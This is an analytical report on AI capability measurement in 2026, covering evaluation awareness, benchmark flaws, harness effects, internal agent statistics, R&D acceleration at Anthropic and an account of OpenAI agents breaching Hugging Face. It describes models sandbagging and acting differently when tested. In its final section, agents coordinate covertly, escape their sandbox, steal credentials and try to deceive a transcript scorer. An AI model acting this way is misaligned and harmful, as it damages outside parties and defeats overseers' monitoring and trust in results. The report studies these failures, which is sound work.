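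Newer measurements show both rises and falls in voiced awareness. Forkast reports that Apollo found it in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Anthropic reports that it was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The rate roughly doubled with the extra training, which fits the pattern in o3.

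The drop from GPT-5.5 to Sol could mean that Sol was less aware of being tested or that it wrote about this awareness less. OpenAI's own data is similarly ambiguous. In a test where the model could falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of capability training and o3's release, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped putting its metagaming into words.

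Researchers can look for awareness of testing that a model doesn't mention by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models using 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt had the model talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the two across all the pairs. This average defines a direction, and a new prompt's position along it indicates how much the prompt resembles a test.

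At each model's best layer, this score correctly ranked a random test prompt against a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of the models' outputs showed no sign of test awareness, and the internal score barely predicted which outputs would show it. Some of the signal may reflect the style of exam questions, because the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary prompts came from real conversations.

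Anthropic has found a similar gap in one of its own models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the company's findings, reports that 6.5% of conversational turns had an internal signal of awareness but no voiced remark, while 0.3% had both. The model therefore voiced its awareness in only about 4% of the turns with a clear internal signal. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

Researchers test whether awareness changes behaviour by strengthening or weakening the corresponding activations and repeating the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that weakening awareness increased covert misconduct and strengthening awareness reduced it. When Anthropic weakened awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6: System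 Card Part 2*. This suggests the ordinary test results were somewhat too favourable. But suspicion may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also protect people in ordinary use.

How much test awareness changes a propensity result depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose two models both overstep their instructions in 10% of runs when they don't recognise the test and 2% when they do. If one recognises 43% of tests and the other 16%, their measured rates will be 6.6% and 8.7%. The second model will look worse even though the two would overstep equally often in use. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested.

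Capability results are less vulnerable to test awareness, because recognising a test does not give a model skills it lacks. The danger is that a model may deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. In one of the o3 tests, the model learned that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. The released version underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of capability training. The researchers saw test awareness rise during training under this rule, but not when they reversed it so that a low score would block deployment. A high score is therefore still good evidence of ability if the model did not cheat, but a low score is harder to interpret when the model has a reason to fail.

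### The audits of SWE-bench

A faulty task can also make a capable model fail. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems that experts selected from the original SWE-bench in 2024 to avoid such faults. By early 2026, progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs.

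OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of the audited problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the instructions didn't mention. One test, for instance, required a particular function name, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what the instructions described. For example, one problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other defects.

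The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set. If no model could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. The apparent slowdown may therefore have come largely from these flaws in the benchmark.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them mentioned a feature from a later release of the software. OpenAI then tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorised answers. All three could reproduce original fixes or specific wording for some tasks, so they had seen those problems in training. The flawed tests lowered the published scores, while memorised answers raised them.

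OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, but had withdrawn the recommendation by July after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

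If every broken task rejected correct solutions, an honest model could score no more than about 70%. The best models scored higher, so they must have passed some broken tasks. They may have done so because weak tests accepted incomplete work or because they copied answers. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from project histories.

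### Harness and computing budget

A harness can limit a model's performance even when every task is sound. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses.

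With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
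|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the second harness than with the maximum in the first. OpenAI's engineers had seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when they preserved its reasoning and condensed the history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long.

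The choice of harness matters when people compare models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still about eight times Sol's score. The Standard result is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter result is closer to what customers can get from OpenAI's own products.

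Budgets also affect results. In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. But the maximum setting cost less than any other, so total cost is a poor measure of how much reasoning went into each move. A more capable setting may need fewer moves and therefore fewer model calls. According to flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, AISI found in June 2026 that scores in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity rose with the number of tokens and attempts. Extra attempts help in practice only if somebody can identify the successful one, which is easy when a reliable test exists and hard when the result is a research paper.

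### Checks and their limits

Reading transcripts is the most direct check for cheating, and it works best when the agent has to reason in writing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes experiments in which models used clues to answer questions they could not otherwise solve. If a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect that it had used it. But AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed cases. Asking the models was also unreliable, because they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Detection also depends on how capable the monitor is relative to the agent, as METR's *Progress Report* for December 2025 to February 2026 notes, so a monitor that worked on one generation of models may fail on the next.

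Checks on transcripts and internal measurements can lose their value if developers train models to pass them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalising suspicious reasoning may teach a model to avoid detection without changing its behaviour. A separate problem is that ARC Prize cannot see the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter harness preserves.

Task audits need to cover passes as well as failures. OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified audit used problems chosen because a model had often failed them, so it was good at finding tests that rejected correct work but poor at finding tests that accepted bad work. The SWE-bench Pro audit looked for both kinds of faulty test, but the engineers examined only tasks that the automated filter had flagged. Private tasks are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders cannot inspect them for faults.

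Testers can publish results for several harnesses and budgets, as ARC Prize now does. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models reason for longer. Such a plateau is not necessarily the limit of a model's ability. In the Standard harness, Astra gained only 3.4 points between the two highest settings, which could have suggested a ceiling not far above 63%, but it scored almost 100% in the other harness.

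## What developers' records of their own agents show

In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published figures on how their own staff use agents to develop AI. These agents handle real requests and work with the company's own code, so nobody has to invent test tasks. The results depend on which tasks staff choose to delegate and on how the company later judges whether an agent succeeded.

### Success rates at OpenAI

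On 6 September, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents between January and July. It uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines past sessions, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and omitted points from its chart that had fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

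Most of METR's human times are measured, whereas OpenAI's are all estimates. Leaving out uncertain outcomes adds another error of unknown size. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

OpenAI extended the series to October in an update on 18 November:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
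|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

According to OpenAI, agents completed these tasks "on their own". The September figures used a looser standard, counting a task as a success even if the researcher had to step in. Over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in that data involved at least one intervention. That share is more informative about autonomy than how long an agent works before it stops, which Anthropic measures for Claude Code. OpenAI also changed its method between the two posts, so the two series do not form a single trend line.

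The rates behind these averages vary widely by kind of work. OpenAI's figures range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for inference software, which runs finished models, with 35% for launching training runs. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

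Part of this spread may come from measuring difficulty in human time. A person who watches a training run for three hours may spend most of that time waiting, so the task can be long without being hard. Three hours of work on inference software probably involves many more decisions, and a mistake in any of them can make the result useless.

Success rates vary so much between kinds of work that the average can change when researchers delegate a different mix of tasks, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and inference software, with the success rates above. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned of this effect.

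The published rise could also understate how much agents improved, if the tasks within each time group became harder. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. OpenAI could separate changes in the tasks from improvement in the agents by giving a fixed sample of October's tasks to the model its researchers used in March.

Judging success is difficult too. TechRadar reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that people then have to correct. An AI classifier that reads the session before anyone finds the mistake will count the session as a success. Code that passes automatic tests but fails a maintainer's review presents the same problem, except that the first judgement comes from the tests instead of an AI system.

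### Running time, spending and ideas

OpenAI's staff now use agents far more than they did in the spring. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the list prices outside customers pay, up from $1,500 in September and a little over $600 in mid-August. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per calendar day, which is eleven times the level in May and about the same as two agents running around the clock for every researcher.

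In September OpenAI had reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The later figure, 5.7, is per calendar day. If researchers work five days a week, that equals about eight agent-workdays per human workday, so running time per researcher more than doubled in about two months. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that such figures show how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that repeats a failed approach all night adds to both running time and spending.

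Some signs of useful output do not depend on a classifier. OpenAI's researchers ask for technical help less often in one of the main channels for it, and the company found no other human-run channel to which the questions had moved. One team stopped holding office hours because fewer people came. The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. That increase is harder to attribute to agents because the company's computing power grew substantially over the same period.

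OpenAI also asked its researchers where their ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all the main ideas they named, although models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

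The interviews are consistent with the results of tests on open research questions, in which agents did the engineering but chose their approaches badly. The interviews are weaker evidence than those tests because they rely on memory, and people may not notice how much a conversation shaped an idea they consider their own.

In one OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having an experienced human engineer and a model from 2024. In another, with 101 respondents, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier agents for three months. The trades were hypothetical, so the answers show how highly researchers rate the tools but do not measure their effect on progress.

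### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic measures how much of its research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so a two-day task counts sixteen times as much as a one-hour task. In one example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed and repaired a fault in a data pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

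The index differs from a success rate because it covers all of the company's research work, including tasks that nobody gave to Claude. It can rise because agents become more reliable or because staff trust them with more work. For example, if a company with 1,000 hours of research work gives agents 520 hours and they succeed at half, they lead 26% of the work. If it gives them only the safest 265 hours and they succeed at 98%, they also lead 26%.

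The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer measure of how often it succeeds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May 2026. This figure excludes rejected code. If Claude wrote ten versions of every change and engineers discarded nine, it would have a 100% share of merged code and a 10% success rate.

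Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

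The R&D Automation Index relies partly on ratings by Claude. A model may overrate work by similar models, or it may overstate the human's role, as Claude sometimes did when it classified customers' records. The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A constant error of either kind would distort the 26% figure but could not by itself produce that rise, though a change in the rating model or its instructions during those months could.

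### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used company records to challenge forecasts that rely on METR's time horizons. From these records he derived 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart is similar to OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it provides no growth rate.

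Naam compares these figures with the horizons that a general capability index would predict for the same companies' models. The predicted horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the respective figures. He finds a gap of more than a hundredfold for the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either kind of forecast predicted.

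The benchmark side of the comparison is extrapolated using the rule of thumb of five index points per doubling. Most of the gap remains without the extrapolation. Naam reads roughly four hours from METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google.

A larger part of the gap could arise because METR and the companies estimate human time differently. METR's contractors are new to each task, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for such an expert, a tenfold correction would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold, and the 15-fold gap with Mythos Preview to 1.5-fold. The correction would be smaller if the estimates are for someone new to the project.

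Real requests can also be ambiguous or impossible, and an agent's tools can break. Benchmark designers try to remove such problems. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for them, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement.

A constant difference in human times cannot explain slow growth, because it would affect June and October equally. Changes in the steepness of the success curve might. METR's formula can be fitted to OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups on a logarithmic scale:

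| Success rates for the two groups | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March: 23% and 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October: 46% and 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| October, if the second rate were 31% | 2 hours 23 minutes | 32 minutes |
| October, if a tenth of all tasks were impossible | 3 hours 1 minute | 26 minutes |

Between March and October, the 50% horizon in this calculation doubled every five months, close to METR's benchmark trend. At its rate of growth, the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. Agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the fitted curve became flatter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similarly flat curve in the METR figures that The Decoder reported.

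The October result matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because only his figure includes an adjustment. Both 80% figures in the calculation are far below two hours, where the data for these two groups start. Lowering a single success rate by four percentage points doubles the October estimate, so the 80% horizon is too sensitive to show whether growth at OpenAI has fallen behind the benchmark trend.

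Naam's comparison is more convincing about the present level of ability. Agents at OpenAI failed more than half of the 2-to-4-hour tasks in October, so a nine-hour benchmark horizon did not mean that an agent could complete most half-day assignments there. This is true whichever explanation for the gap is correct.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Naam's predictions and the main estimates of how fast AI is improving both rest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or a company's version of it. Epoch AI designed the index to compare models that have taken different benchmarks. It adds a steepness *k* for each benchmark to the formula from item response theory. For a model of ability *C* and a benchmark of difficulty *D*, the predicted score is:

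score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

A fitting procedure finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce the known scores. If one model was tested only on an easy benchmark and another only on a hard one, the procedure can still compare them through other models tested on both. Adding ten points to every *C* and every *D* would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, as is the size of a point. An index of 160 therefore doesn't mean that a model is twice as capable as one with an index of 80.

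Differences in the rate of growth are easier to interpret. Epoch AI finds that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. At five points per doubling of the 80% time horizon, this is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. OpenAI's version, which also includes tests the company developed, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or one doubling every 3.7 months. These doubling times are close to METR's, but they don't independently support METR's estimate, because the five-point rule comes from METR's data.

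An index of this kind measures only what its benchmarks test. An internal Anthropic model, Model 2, scored just 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version, the AECI. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that gap would be about a month of progress, yet Model 2 did much better on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A general index can miss much of the improvement in a model trained mainly for research.

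### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and how much AI had contributed. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and interviews with about 15 key staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

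The AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times. METR's range is wider because it also reflects doubts about what the index measures.

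Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these models finished training between July and October. Including unreleased models makes the estimate more current, but outsiders cannot test them.

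METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. If progress rose to 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and other causes for 0.18. Without AI, progress would have been about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI would have multiplied the company's pace by about 1.6.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed is different from the company's. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, describes how the two are related:

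overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Here *s* is the share of the work that becomes faster and *k* is how many times faster it gets. If AI made 41% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the overall speedup would be 1.6. Making that 41% instantaneous would raise the speedup only to 1.7, because the other 59% would take as long as before. OpenAI similarly expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and limit progress. A twelvefold gain on some tasks is therefore compatible with METR's estimate, although the polls do not establish that it occurred.

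Most of the gain came from AI assisting people, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company can thus develop AI much faster with agents that still fail many of their tasks, if people can quickly discard the failures.

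The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

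METR's interval extends well above and below two, so the index alone cannot settle the question. The estimate also depends on the baseline, and METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a fair baseline were 20% higher, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the effect of AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

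### Disagreement over the causes

More computing power is the most obvious explanation for the acceleration other than AI assistance. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic still used more computing power each year, but that steady growth was already part of the earlier trend, so it does not explain why models began to improve faster.

A single large model could also make a year look unusually productive. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026, before METR's review) that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times larger. A jump in size makes progress come sooner than it otherwise would, and a company cannot keep making such jumps. Todd considered this explanation more plausible than a feedback loop in which AI made Anthropic's researchers much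 more productive, but he could not rule out the loop.

If the earlier rate was 10 points a year and Anthropic gained 19 points in the following year, with five of them due to an unusually large model, the other 14 would be only 1.4 times the earlier rate. Results from later models make model size a less convincing explanation. According to the newsletter thezvi, the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of growth, but the internal models do not fit that account. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards.

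According to Naam's summary of an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. A company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without increasing training compute any faster. The spending explanation overlaps with METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, because money spent on running agents is an input and the work those agents do is AI assistance. If a company doubles its budget for agents and research speeds up, the same gain can be attributed to both spending and AI.

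If progress depends mainly on spending, it should slow when budgets grow more slowly, but if better models speed up research at the same cost, each generation could help produce the next one sooner. Naam notes that Imas and Garicano's analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the assessment and is not confident in that conclusion.

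Naam also argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can adopt methods others have already shown to work, and may slow down once it reaches the front. OpenAI's figures partly support this argument. Its researchers also rely heavily on agents, yet its index has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's measure for leading models.

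That comparison is less direct than METR's comparison of Anthropic with its own past. Epoch AI's measure covers the industry since late 2024, includes different benchmarks, and overlaps with the period when OpenAI's researchers were already using agents. OpenAI also sharply cut its reinforcement learning for part of the summer of 2026, while its teams moved their work into a more secure research environment.

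## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The agents had been assigned ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Fortune (2026) called the break-in "the first significant autonomous AI hack". After the break-in, OpenAI moved its research into a more secure environment.

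Three accounts cover different parts of the event. Hugging Face's account is based on its own server records, and OpenAI's technical report is based on the systems where the agents ran. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents' messages and written reasoning, which the three examined at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

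### Precursors in May and June

The behaviour began at least two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet using online files. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal store from which OpenAI's agents install software. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. On 12 May, another agent needed a file it could not access and left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and began to add their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, partly by using information posted there.

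On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store, which they used until 4 July. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' heavy traffic crashed the store on 4 July. Staff found the intrusion the next day, took the store offline and rebuilt it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages between agents were. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

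OpenAI later found that training had rewarded related behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the training software rewarded it. In one training run for the main model in the July attack, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

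### From a request for help to a breach

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, though it has not published the exact number. Many of the agents ran for several days. Each agent was instructed to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Around 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for abilities including persistence and working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

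Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the rebuilt store. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages there. By the end of 13 July, Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on this board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The main events, in Coordinated Universal Time, were:

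| Time | What the agents reached or did |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | The public internet, from the rebuilt environment |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | First message on the main board |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Commands running in another organisation's workspace at the cloud company Modal |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Login credentials of Hugging Face users, which were exposed on the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Internal data from a Hugging Face production server |
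| 11 July, 16:07 | First command running on a production server |
| 12 July, early morning | Administrator-level access within Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Copies of private source code |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Administrator access to OpenAI's own software store, for the second time |

The agents eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging service. According to OpenAI, they went from a first command on one server to high-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The agents changed one private repository and proposed a code change there, but it never reached a released product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and no evidence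 of tampering with public models or datasets.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The average was more than 160 an hour for four and a half days, but the pace was very uneven. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these runs, but do not know which. The remaining agents then took more credentials and the source code, until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

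OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was under way. After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Agents running on a different internal model had found material that the earlier agents had left in the software store, and used it to regain administrator access and move further into OpenAI's systems. Staff stopped the ExploitGym runs and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

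### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

An agent passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving a flag from the program it attacks. Many tasks were faulty because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs have this problem. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If the creators' estimate is right, models have produced correct answers on at least 70 of the faulty tasks, presumably by routes the test did not intend.

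Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were impossible ones. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking its program. They inferred from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because the scorer would find the evidence. Most of their work over the following days was an attempt to deceive this transcript check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. They could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

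To do this, some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, some tried to alter the records of their own actions, and some looked for information about the scorer. Hugging Face seemed useful because it hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark, which the agents hoped would reveal how the scoring worked. Some also thought that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the scorer or to the target programs.

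Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The tools found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, an interest in task solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a broader interest in credentials and shared systems in 66. When the tools had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

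OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, saying that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online. In both accounts, the agents wanted to pass the test, and harming Hugging Face was not the purpose. Keeping answers out of reach would remove much of the incentive if the agents mainly wanted answers, but would have made little difference if they mainly wanted to deceive the scorer, since they already had the flags. The agents' use of the calculated flags favours the view that they mainly wanted to deceive the scorer, but one agent could have both motives, and the classification is too rough to show how common each was.

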